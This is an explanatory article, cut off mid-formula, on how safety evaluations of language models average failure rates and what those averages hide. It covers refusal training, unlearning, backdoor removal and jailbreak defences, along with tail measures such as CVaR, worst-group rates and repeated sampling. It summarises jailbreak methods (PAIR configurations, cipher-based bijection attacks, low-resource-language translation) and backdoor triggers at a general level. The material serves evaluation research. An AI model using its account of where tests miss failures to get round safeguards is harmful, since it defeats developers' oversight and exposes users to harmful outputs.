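# Averages and worst cases in evaluations of AI safety interventions

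## What do safety evaluations average over, and what can that hide?

An AI safety intervention is a change that developers make to an AI model, or to the software around it, to prevent behavior they do not want. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models build an answer piece by piece, normally choosing each one at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. To check whether an intervention worked, researchers run the changed model on a set of test cases, count the failures and publish an average.

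Very different models can have the same average failure rate. A model with a 1% failure rate may fail occasionally on every test case, or it may fail every time on one case in a hundred and never on the rest. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters, and about when an evaluation should report the spread of failures and the worst failures alongside the mean.

### Four interventions and their headline numbers

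Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests its developer prohibits, such as help with a poison or a phishing site. OpenAI trained o3 this way, but for GPT-5 Thinking it switched to the method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which emphasizes whether the answer itself is safe. The usual score is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmless response. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the release) reports a share of 94.67% for the model alone and 99.53% on claude.ai, which adds its own standing instructions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measures the opposite, a compliance rate, which is the share of all prompts that get a compliant response.

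Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) defines the goal as a model that behaves on the chosen data, called the forget set, as if it had never trained on them, and keeps everything else. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) distinguishes privacy cases, where the exact records must be removed, from copyright and safety cases, where everything a model could derive from those records must be removed too. The main metric is usually accuracy on questions about the forget set, where lower is better. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) instead averages the probability that the model still gives the original answer.

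A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger, such as a certain phrase. Backdoor removal changes the model so that it answers triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared removal methods by mean attack success rate, here the share of triggered prompts that still produce the attacker's output. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) averages this rate again across word, sentence and paragraph triggers, and reports 2.92% to 5.88% depending on the model. Some of the remaining successes may never have been caused by the backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), one backdoored model produced the attacker's output on 89% of triggered prompts and on 18% of the same prompts without the trigger, because it complied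 with some harmful requests anyway.

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around refusal training, using role-play, translation, a cipher or a string of odd characters. Defences include further training against such prompts and separate classifiers that screen the conversation. Evaluations again measure the share of attacks that succeed, or the share that fail. For example, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

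### One evaluation, step by step

A laboratory that wants to know whether its refusal training worked starts by choosing items. An item is one unit of the test, such as a harmful request in this case, or a fact to forget or a prompt containing a trigger in other tests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that common safety datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that papers often use fewer, sometimes 40 or 50. Sets of this size leave wide error bars. They calculate that 75 failures in 150 prompts are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 42% to 58%. If the laboratory is testing a jailbreak defence, it then uses an attack to rewrite each item.

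Many studies take one answer per item by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but chatbots don't run this way. Beyer and colleagues object that a model can look robust under greedy decoding and still produce harmful text fairly often under ordinary sampling.

A judge then marks each answer as a failure or not. The judge may be a person, a list of rules or another model, and this choice can affect the result more than anything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to three open models after translating them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successful jailbreaks in 150 cases. A language model judge, which also scored how specific and convincing the answers were,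 counted 4. The researchers read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 were translations of the request back into English.

Finally, the laboratory divides failures by items, and even this step needs a rule for what to count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that "attack success rate" normally means the share of goals (harmful requests) reached, rather than the share of attacks that succeed, and that some studies count a goal as reached if any one of many attempts succeeds. The paper re-examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%, and finds that the first had 392 answers per request to choose from while the second had only one.

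### The averages inside the average

Underneath all this sits a quantity that a single answer per item cannot measure. Write p_i for the per-item failure rate: the probability that item i produces the unwanted output when the model answers it afresh. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query risk. The mean failure rate over n items is

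mean = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that when a model answers an item only once, the observed failure rate on that item is either 0 or 1, whatever p_i is. Testing each item once gives a fair estimate of the mean but almost no information about any particular p_i. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts from the point that an item with no observed failure may have passed by chance.

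The headline figure already averages over samples and items. In jailbreak studies it may also average over attacks, since most methods have settings to choose. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, in nine configurations on 100 prompts against the open model Mistral-7B. The configurations averaged 39.7% success and the best reached 69%, but at least one configuration succeeded on 88% of the prompts. The gap between average and best was wider for bijection learning, which teaches the model a cipher and then makes the request in code. Its 36 configurations averaged 16% and the best reached 81%, while at least one succeeded on every prompt. The average, the best configuration's rate and the share of prompts on which any configuration succeeded are all correct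 measures of how often an attack works.

An overall average can also hide poor results on one group of prompts. Anthropic's harmless response rate pools prompts from 16 policy areas and seven languages. The bare Fable 5.1 scored nearly two points below Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of that gap to a single area, illegal substances. If the prompts were spread evenly over the 112 combinations of area and language, a model could fail every prompt in one combination and still score 99.1%.

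Training runs are the average that readers are least likely to think of, because often there is only one run. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers 75 times over with nothing changed but the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, and then applied unlearning to each. For one deterministic method, accuracy on the forgotten class varied between the trained models with a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points. For another it did not vary at all. Repeating only the unlearning step is a poor remedy. With I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average is

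(training variance + unlearning variance / J) / I

and a larger J shrinks only the unlearning part. Lanyon and colleagues found the same problem in language models.

### Two models with the same mean

If an item has failure rate p and someone tries it k times, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same p. Sending the same words in k fresh conversations fits that assumption. An attacker who instead reads each refusal and rewords the request may succeed much more often than the formula predicts. If the provider closes the account after ten suspicious tries, the prediction is too high. The any-of-k rate of a whole test is the share of items that fail at least once in k attempts.

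Suppose we test two models on 100 items. Model A has a 1% chance of failing each item. Model B always fails one item and never fails the other 99. Both have a mean failure rate of 1%.

| Attempts per item | Model A: expected share of items that fail at least once | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1% |

One pass through the test will not reliably distinguish A from B. B fails exactly once. A also fails exactly once in about 37% of passes, and in another 37% it does not fail at all. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so for a fixed mean the any-of-k rate is highest when failures are spread evenly across items and lowest when they are concentrated on as few items as possible. Any other model with a 1% mean on these 100 items therefore has an any-of-k rate between those of A and B.

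Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 chat models 49 times on each of 100 harmful prompts while raising the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The failure rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that failed at least once in 49 tries rose. Many prompts had become less likely to fail, but others had gone from a failure rate of practically zero to one slightly above it, which often produces at least one failure in 49 tries.

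If requests hit all the items equally, models A and B do the same amount of damage, with one failure per hundred requests. A is worse against a patient attacker, who can get nearly anything on the list by asking 500 times. Such an attacker is conspicuous, though, and Beyer and colleagues note that providers can more easily filter out floods of near-identical prompts.

B is worse for anyone who cares about the one bad item. If the item is a recipe for a nerve agent, everyone who asks for it gets it on the first try, without unusual traffic that could reveal them. If it is a private person's address that unlearning should have deleted, the intervention did not work for that person. Users also don't have to spread their requests evenly across items, and they probably won't once they learn about the weak spot. B is easier to fix than A, though, because its failure is confined to one item, which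 an engineer can reproduce at will and patch, provided somebody thought to include that item in the test.

So the ranking depends on who is asking, how often they can ask and how much harm each failure does, and the 1% figure includes none of these facts. A summary such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean over the worst X% of items, separates A from B but also leaves out those facts.

### Three things people call the worst case

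People who find the mean insufficient tend to ask for "the worst case", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Some use "worst case" to mean the item with the largest p_i in the test. That p_i is 1% for A and 100% for B. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses a narrow version of this in its "worst-case evaluation", which tries nine paraphrases of a question and takes the worst result. Models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts answered far more of the questions correctly under this evaluation than with a single wording.

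Other researchers keep the item fixed and look for its rarest output. Angell and colleagues distinguish the range of inputs that draw harmful answers from the range of answers to a single input, and argue that existing tests mostly explore the inputs. Some of their requests produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. Such a request would rank near the bottom by failure rate, but it still matters for a service that handles billions of queries a day.

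In security work, "worst case" usually refers to the strongest attacker, who can change the input. A static attack replays a set list of prompts, while an adaptive attack revises its attempts in response to the defence. For the static list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of attacks that the model refused. For the adaptive attackers, it gives a "worst-case defender success rate", under which the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts the attacker is allowed. This figure reflects the worst case found with the attackers OpenAI had available, and a better attacker could push it lower.

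Success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in the others. Model A does well on average on every item but in rare cases gives a bad output on each, while model B has no rare outputs but fails completely on its worst item. Sampling a fixed list 10,000 times per item won't test a request that is missing from the list. A list ten times as long, with one answer per item, will probably miss an output that occurs once in 10,000 tries. An adaptive attacker can find both missing requests and rare outputs, but only within the range its method searches.

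## Which numbers describe the worst part of a distribution?

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 harmful requests, and the model gives a harmful answer to each of them 80% of the time. After the developer trains it to refuse, the model never gives a harmful answer to 90 of the requests, but it still does so 5% of the time on eight and 80% of the time on two. The mean rate of harmful answers has dropped from 80% to 2%, the same as if the rate were now 2% on every request. The two unchanged requests are the residue, meaning the test items on which the unwanted behaviour persists after an intervention that worked on most others.

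Statisticians have several ways to summarise the bad end of a distribution, which they call the tail. Whether a summary shows the two items often depends on a cutoff that someone chose before looking at the data.

### Summaries of the tail

If p_(k) is the k-th highest failure rate among the items, the maximum is p_(1). It is 80% both before and after the training, so at least one item still fails 80% of the time. But the maximum would be the same if all hundred items did. It also depends on a single item, so one misjudged item can change it.

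A quantile is the rate that a given share of items does not exceed:

q_β = the smallest x such that at least a share β of the items have p_i ≤ x

People in finance call it value at risk. In the example 98 of the 100 items fail at most 5% of the time, so the 95% quantile is 5%. It misses the residue completely, and it would still be 5% if the two items failed every single time. The 99% quantile is 80%. Whoever settles on the 95% quantile has agreed in advance to ignore the worst five items in a hundred. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, object to quantiles for this reason and prefer CVaR, which over the worst m items is

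CVaR = (p_(1) + p_(2) + … + p_(m)) / m

CVaR over the worst 5% of the example is (80 + 80 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 35%. It does reflect the residue, but it averages the two bad items with three mild ones, so five items at 35% each would give the same figure. CVaR is 80% over the worst 2% and 20% over the worst 10%, so it means very little unless the percentage is reported with it.

The formula needs some care when items tie. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, write CVaR as the mean of everything at or above the 95% quantile. Without ties this comes to nearly the same thing. Here, though, eight items tie at the quantile, so the formula takes in ten items instead of five and gives 20%. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, avoid the problem by averaging the quantiles themselves:

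CVaR_β = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ q_u du, with u running from β to 1

This version gives 35%.

The share of items above a threshold t is the easiest summary to explain:

S(t) = (number of items with p_i > t) / n

With t at 50%, the share falls from 100% to 2%, which is exactly the residue. With t at 1%, it falls only to 10%, because the eight mild items also count. Any threshold from 5% up to just under 80% isolates the two bad items, but real data may have no such gap between mild and bad items.

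| Summary | Question | Before | After | Are the two items visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | How often does an average item fail? | 80% | 2% | No |
| Maximum | How often does the worst item fail? | 80% | 80% | Yes, but not how many there are |
| 95% quantile | What rate do 95% of items not exceed? | 80% | 5% | No |
| 99% quantile | What rate do 99% of items not exceed? | 80% | 80% | Yes, but not how many there are |
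| CVaR, worst 5% | How often do the worst five items fail on average? | 80% | 35% | Partly |
| Share above 50% | How many items fail more often than not? | 100% | 2% | Yes, with their number |
| Worst of five topics, 20 items each | How often does the worst topic fail? | 80% | 4% to 10% | Hardly |

Plotting S(t) for every t avoids having to choose a threshold. After the training, the curve starts at 10%, drops to 2% when t reaches 5%, stays flat until 80%, which is the residue, and then falls to zero. The reader can get most of the other summaries from the plot. The maximum is the value of t where the curve reaches zero, and the mean is the area under the curve (10% × 0.05 + 2% × 0.75 = 2%). A plot takes more room than a single number and is awkward to fit in a table of twenty models, which is probably why papers tend to print the number.

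All of this requires several answers per item, and having only one distorts CVaR more than it distorts the mean. If 100 items each have a true failure rate of 2%, one pass through the test produces about two failures, so the worst five items appear to fail about 40% of the time, when the true CVaR is 2%. With fifty answers per item, the estimate is still about 7%, more than three times the true value, because sorting by observed rate selects items that failed more often by chance along with those that have higher true failure rates.

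### Worst groups

An older convention in machine learning addresses the same worry by reporting accuracy on the worst of several named groups beside the average. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) examines networks that are accurate on average but consistently fail on atypical groups, because they rely on patterns that hold for most of the data but not for those groups. Its method minimises the loss on the worst group during training. Combined with stronger measures against overfitting, this raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks while keeping average accuracy high.

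For a safety test the equivalent is the worst-group rate:

worst-group rate = the largest, over all groups g, of the mean p_i in g

How well the worst-group rate works depends on the groups. If the 100 items in the example divide into five topics of 20, the rate after training lies between 4%, if the two bad items are in different topics, and 10%, if they share a topic with all eight mild ones. A reader could not tell from either figure that some requests still work 80% of the time. If the developer had grouped the items by language and the two bad items were the only ones in Zulu, the rate would be 80%. A worst-group rate therefore finds the failures that somebody suspected when choosing the groups. It has one practical advantage over CVaR, because the groups are chosen before anyone sees the results and luck does not affect which items each group contains.

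A group mean can also hide variation inside the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still reports worst-group accuracy beside the average, and notes that the average weights each group by its size, which makes gaps between groups less visible. One rival method had slightly better worst-group accuracy on the original data, but its performance dropped by about 34.7% when the researchers changed which kinds of examples made up the minority group.

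### Adding severity

So far an insulting joke and a bomb design have counted the same. The simplest repair gives each item a severity s_i and averages the products:

expected harm = (p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + … + p_n s_n) / n

Suppose the two unmoved items are requests for insulting jokes and one of the eight mild items is a request for a bomb design. The bomb item has severity 100 and all the others have severity 1. Each joke item contributes 0.8 to the sum and the bomb item contributes 5, or 72% of the total. The bomb item now deserves the most attention, even though it fails only 5% of the time. But it outweighs a joke item only if its severity is above 16, and the developer cannot determine by experiment whether a bomb design is 10, 100 or 10,000 times worse than a joke.

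A developer can avoid the weights by reporting failures separately for each level of severity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* uses four levels, from negligible to high, based on how bad the content is and how likely it is to cause harm in practice. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were of moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high). These are shares of unsafe replies, so the chance of a moderately or highly harmful reply is the share multiplied by the failure rate, which was also lower for GPT-5 Thinking.

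Human reviewers found a similar pattern on requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 15% of o3's replies and 10% of GPT-5 Thinking's as unsafe, a fall of a third, but the share they put in the worst category fell by half. Severity and frequency can also move in opposite directions. In a comparison of two otherwise matched models, the new training method produced slightly more failures on openly malicious requests for illicit help, but OpenAI's researchers judged that the additional failures were probably less severe, which a plain failure rate would not show.

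Most published work leaves severity out. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. Of these papers, 66 included attack success rates and 21 included harm scores. Papers that start from a graded score often turn it into a yes or no, and the choice of cutoff can change the success rate. Using one judge's scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as success, but 1.3% when only a 5 did. With another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% across cutoffs because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 10.

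They compared eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies. All eight rejected 918 replies and all eight accepted 10, so every disagreement fell on the remaining 112. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. The first author did this labelling alone, so the labels are hardly final. Still, judges agree about the bulk of a distribution and disagree about the part that tail summaries describe, so a CVaR or a maximum depends more on the choice of judge than a mean does.

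### Matching items before and after

A table that follows each item through the intervention gives the developer more than any summary of the two distributions:

| Number of items | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80% | 0% | −80 points |
| 8 | 80% | 5% | −75 points |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | none |

The two averages differ by 78 points, but no item improved by exactly that amount. A real table would have a row for each item, so the developer could look up the two that did not change and see what they have in common.

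The advantage of comparing results item by item is clearer in a second round. Suppose the developer patches the model again and repeats the test, and once more 90 items never fail, eight fail 5% of the time and two fail 80% of the time. The mean, every quantile, CVaR, the maximum and the full plot are all the same as in the previous round. The patch may have had no effect, or it may have fixed both of the bad items and broken two that had been fine. Only an item-by-item comparison can distinguish these cases.

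*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing results for each item, in a common format, should be the norm. It says that, for AI benchmarks in general, these results let other researchers check whether a test measures what it is meant to, reproduce the findings and compare them across studies. In safety tests, publishing the requests that still work would also help attackers. A developer could publish the rates under item codes and keep the wording private.

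### Better at every threshold

Choosing between two models is harder than describing one, because the summaries may disagree. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, borrow a stricter comparison from economics called stochastic dominance. In their paper higher scores are better. Turned round for failure rates, model X dominates model Y at first order if

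S_X(t) ≤ S_Y(t) for every threshold t

For any threshold rate, X has no more items above it than Y does. Equivalently, no quantile of X is higher than the same quantile of Y. Anyone who prefers fewer failures should therefore prefer X, even if people disagree about which rate is too high.

The trained model in the example dominates the original because it never has more items above a threshold than the original does. But dominance permits ties, so this result hides that training did not improve the very top, where the two distributions tie at 80%.

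Often neither model dominates. For example, a second model might fail 2% of the time on every item. At a threshold of 1%, the trained model looks better, because 10 of its items exceed the threshold, compared with 100 for the second model. At 3% the trained model looks worse, because the same 10 items exceed the threshold and none of the second model's do. Second-order dominance can settle such cases by comparing CVaR at every level instead of the quantiles. The second model's CVaR is 2% at all levels. The trained model's is 2% over the whole test and higher over any smaller share of the worst items, so the second model has second-order dominance.

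Nitsure and colleagues argue that anyone averse to risk ought to accept this verdict. Risk aversion here means that an extra percentage point of failure does more damage on an item that already fails often. This reasonably describes a hospital or a regulator, but it does not fit defence against a patient attacker, who gains far more when an item's failure rate goes from 0% to 2% than when it goes from 78% to 80%. The rival is therefore the weaker model against such an attacker, even though it dominates.

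Full dominance is rare in real data, and a finite sample cannot establish it at every level, so Nitsure and colleagues also use a weaker version. They square the gap between the two curves, add it up where X is worse, and divide by the same sum over the whole range. The ratio is 0 if X fully dominates and 1 if Y does, and X "almost" dominates if the ratio is below a tolerance such as 0.25. To rank many models without setting a tolerance, they average each model's ratios against all the others.

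They tried this on 12 models answering 5,000 instructions, with eight automatic quality measures combined into one score. Google's Flan-T5 came close to last in the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard figure for how often a model beats the others. This result counts against win rates more than against averages, because a plain mean reflects the size of each defeat and a win rate does not. In a second experiment, five models completed about 20,000 toxic and harmless prompts ten times each, and the first-order and second-order rankings agreed with few exceptions. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) later extended the test to several measures at once, to account for how they depend on one another.

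Nitsure and colleagues also point out that the standard deviation, the most familiar measure of spread, is not consistent with second-order dominance. It penalises unusually good results as well as unusually bad ones. In the 100-item example, it rises from 0 to about 11 percentage points even though no item gets worse.

### Do similar averages hide different tails?

The case for tail summaries would be strongest if models with the same mean often had very different tails. SHARP tests this directly. Abhishek and colleagues collected one reply to each of 901 socially sensitive prompts from each of 11 models. Three language models, which were not told which model had written each reply, scored the replies for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. Each score h runs from 0 to 1, and a reply's total is the sum of −log(1 − h) over the four scores. The total is 0 for a harmless reply and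 rises steeply as any score approaches 1. The researchers then computed each model's mean and its CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts.

The abstract reports that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but the paper's results do not support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.449) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.463) have the closest means in the lower half of the range, and their CVaRs, 3.78 and 3.50, differ by 8%. Three other models have means between 1.21 and 1.32, and their CVaRs range from 5.29 to 5.99, a spread of 13%. The paper describes a threefold gap in CVaR between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat, but their means differ eightfold. Across all 11 models, the highest mean is about 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only five times the lowest.

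The two rankings are also nearly the same. Of the eleven models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. The paper presents a different pair, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, as an example of a decision that changes when one looks at the tail, but its table ranks them seventh and eighth by both measures. The difference in their CVaRs is 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 1.25, so their CVaRs may not actually differ.

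On this evidence, CVaR adds little to the mean for ranking models, though one study with one reply per prompt is not enough to settle the question. Two of the three judges were also among the models under test, which Abhishek and colleagues warn may bias the scores. In the same data, the worst 5% of prompts account for about 54% of the total score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the lowest mean, and about 19% for Llama 3.1 405B, which has the highest. If safety interventions work in a similar way, improving the average will leave more of the remaining harm concentrated in a few items, which is a reason to examine those items individually.

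### Guaranteed limits, and what they assume

Every figure so far describes the items in a test, but a developer also wants to know about the requests that users will send. Snell and colleagues use test results to calculate upper limits on the mean, the quantiles and CVaR for those requests. All the limits hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The method begins by sorting the n observed losses, where a loss is any score for which higher is worse. For each loss, it calculates the minimum share of the population that must lie at or below that value. This calculation needs only n and the loss's position in the sorted list, because the ranks of random draws behave the same way for any distribution. Together, these shares describe the worst population compatible with the data, which gives an upper limit on every quantile. Averaging these limits gives an upper limit on the summary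 the developer wants. That summary is the mean if all quantiles get equal weight, or CVaR if only the top 5% do.

The method has no data above the largest observation, so it assumes the highest possible loss there. With 100 observations, we can be 95% confident only that about 97% of the population lies at or below the largest one. The method must therefore count the other 3% as failing every time, which alone raises the upper limit on CVaR over the worst 5% to at least 59%, compared with an observed value of 35% in the 100-item example.

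Snell and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in practice. On an image recognition task, their best upper bound on the mean loss was 0.055, compared with an actual value of 0.048. Their best upper bound on CVaR was 0.419, compared with an actual value of 0.207, and an older general-purpose technique gave 1.0, which rules out no possible value. Chen and colleagues later obtained tighter bounds on CVaR for human ratings of harm by using a normal approximation, but their proof holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. They also count a refusal as zero harm, so a model could meet any target by refusing everything.

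*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2024) applies these limits to the choice of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. The researchers tested 20 candidate prompts on 3,500 user queries and required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies would score no more than 0.05 for toxicity. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness score broke this limit. When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the chatbot recommended a bomb under that prompt but refused under the most helpful prompt that met the limit. The experiment gives good reason to set a limit on harm before maximising helpfulness. However, because it compares average helpfulness with a quantile of toxicity, it does not show that using average toxicity instead of the quantile would have led to a worse choice.

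The guarantees also require each test item to be an independent random draw from the distribution of requests that the model will face in use. Ordinary user queries may come close to meeting this condition, but safety tests usually don't. Researchers write the requests themselves or collect attacks that worked before, and an attacker has no reason to choose from those requests.

Zollo and colleagues offer a partial remedy for changes in the mix of requests. The developer collects unscored examples of the new requests and trains a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of request is among them than in the old data. The method then resamples the scored data to match the new mix and raises the limit to allow for errors in the estimates. It assumes that the same request would get equally harmful replies in both settings. In a trial on deliberately hostile prompts, the true median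 toxicity was 0.00083, above the unadjusted limit of 0.00078, so the guarantee failed. The adjusted limit of 0.01541 held, but it was nearly 19 times the true value. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample directly from the prompts real attackers will try, though the adjustment needs a sample of future hostile prompts.

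## What changes when the same request is tried many times?

A chatbot that refuses a request once may answer it on the twentieth try. Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request has a 99% chance of starting as a refusal and a 1% chance of starting as a real answer. Greedy decoding produces the refusal every time, so a test that uses it records a failure rate of zero. Under ordinary sampling, the harmful answer comes up about once in a hundred conversations.

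One ordinary sample per item still gives an unbiased estimate of the mean failure rate, but a greedy answer only shows the kind of reply the model is most likely to give. If every item has a failure rate of 1%, the measured rate under greedy decoding will usually be 0%, however many items the test contains. Greedy decoding can also overstate failure, because an item that fails 60% of the time under sampling will probably fail under greedy decoding and count as 100%. In safety tests it mostly understates failure, since models with refusal training are more likely to refuse than comply with most harmful requests.

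### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues measured how much an evaluation misses when it uses a single greedy answer per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. Each model answered every request once by greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

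| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the greedy column, 1.6% represents five requests and 0.3% represents one. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 differ by two requests under greedy decoding and by 47 percentage points after 10,000 samples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. With repeated sampling, Llama fails on fewer requests than Qwen at first, but on more after 1,000 samples per request. The rest of the ranking is the same in both columns.

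These are small open models that answered in a single turn without reasoning first, so the percentages are weak evidence about the large models behind commercial chatbots. The two columns differ in decoding method as well as number of answers, so some of the increase may come from the switch to sampling alone. A request that drew one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as one that drew 5,000. Some of those single harmful answers may be mistakes by the judge, since it graded 10,000 answers to each request.

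*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "concealed risk" for a request that greedy testing misses because the greedy answer is safe but at least one of k sampled answers is harmful. A request is a "deterministic failure" if the greedy answer is harmful, and it is robust if every answer is safe. By these definitions, the Llama-3.1-8B results above come to 1.6% deterministic failures, at least 72% concealed risks and at most 26% robust requests.

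Joshi and colleagues report their own split of requests for seven models, with eight samples per request. For Phi-2, the weakest model, 60% of requests are deterministic failures, 15% are concealed risks and 25% are robust. The corresponding figures are 6%, 26% and 68% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 3%, 25% and 72% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that greedy tests miss a larger share of the risk in stronger models, because concealed risks rise from 20% of all failing requests for Phi-2 to 89% for the DeepSeek model.

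These numbers are better read as an illustration than as measurements. The table's caption attributes the trend to "our simulations", and for all seven models, every request that fails under greedy decoding also fails at least once in eight samples, which need not happen in real data. Even at face value, the concealed share stays between 25% and 27% for the five models with the fewest greedy failures, so the hidden proportion of the risk grows among them because there are fewer visible failures.

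The split also depends on k. A request with a failure rate of 1% has only an 8% chance of producing at least one failure in eight samples, so most such requests would count as robust.

### More answers do not change the mean

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares shallow and deep testing on the same prompts. Its method, APST, borrows from the stress tests engineers run on electronics. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. The shallow test used three answers per prompt at temperature 0. The deep test used 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

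Asking a hundred times at temperature 0 can be useful because the answers often vary, even though temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which should make them identical. As Joshi and colleagues explain, the order in which a server adds up numbers can depend on which other users' requests it is processing, and the order affects the rounding. If two candidate words are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

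In the shallow test, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma scored nearly the same, at 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the deep test at the same temperature, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. According to the study, only repeated sampling reveals this difference.

That explanation is incomplete, because taking more samples makes a mean more precise without changing its expected value. The scoring gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for an answer that neither clearly refuses nor gives direct help, and nothing for harmful text or gibberish. In the deep test, 80.5% of Gemma's answers were safe and 14.1% fell into the half-point category, for a score of about 0.88. The same calculation gives 0.92 for GPT-OSS. The test with three answers per prompt should have produced scores close to these, but its scores were much higher, so something other than the number of answers must have differed between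 the two tests.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS if only harmful answers count, 11 times as often if half-point answers also count, and 2.5 times as often if gibberish counts too. Gibberish made up most of GPT-OSS's failures at temperature 0. GPT-OSS also failed less often at temperature 0.8 (about 3%) than at temperature 0, so greedy decoding does not always understate a model's failure rate.

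Repetition changed one result in the expected direction. For all four models, fewer prompts got through the deep test without any failure than through the shallow one.

The study then multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to predict incidents in use, which gives about 19,500 per 100,000 queries for Gemma. This assumes that users' queries resemble the 90 prompts. If users send each prompt equally often, the prediction depends only on the mean failure rate. The spread across prompts starts to matter when someone keeps trying the same request.

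### Why the growth slows down

Write H(k) for the expected share of items that have not failed after k attempts, which is one minus the any-of-k rate. If attempts are independent, item i holds out with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so

H(k) = [(1 − p_1)^k + (1 − p_2)^k + … + (1 − p_n)^k] / n

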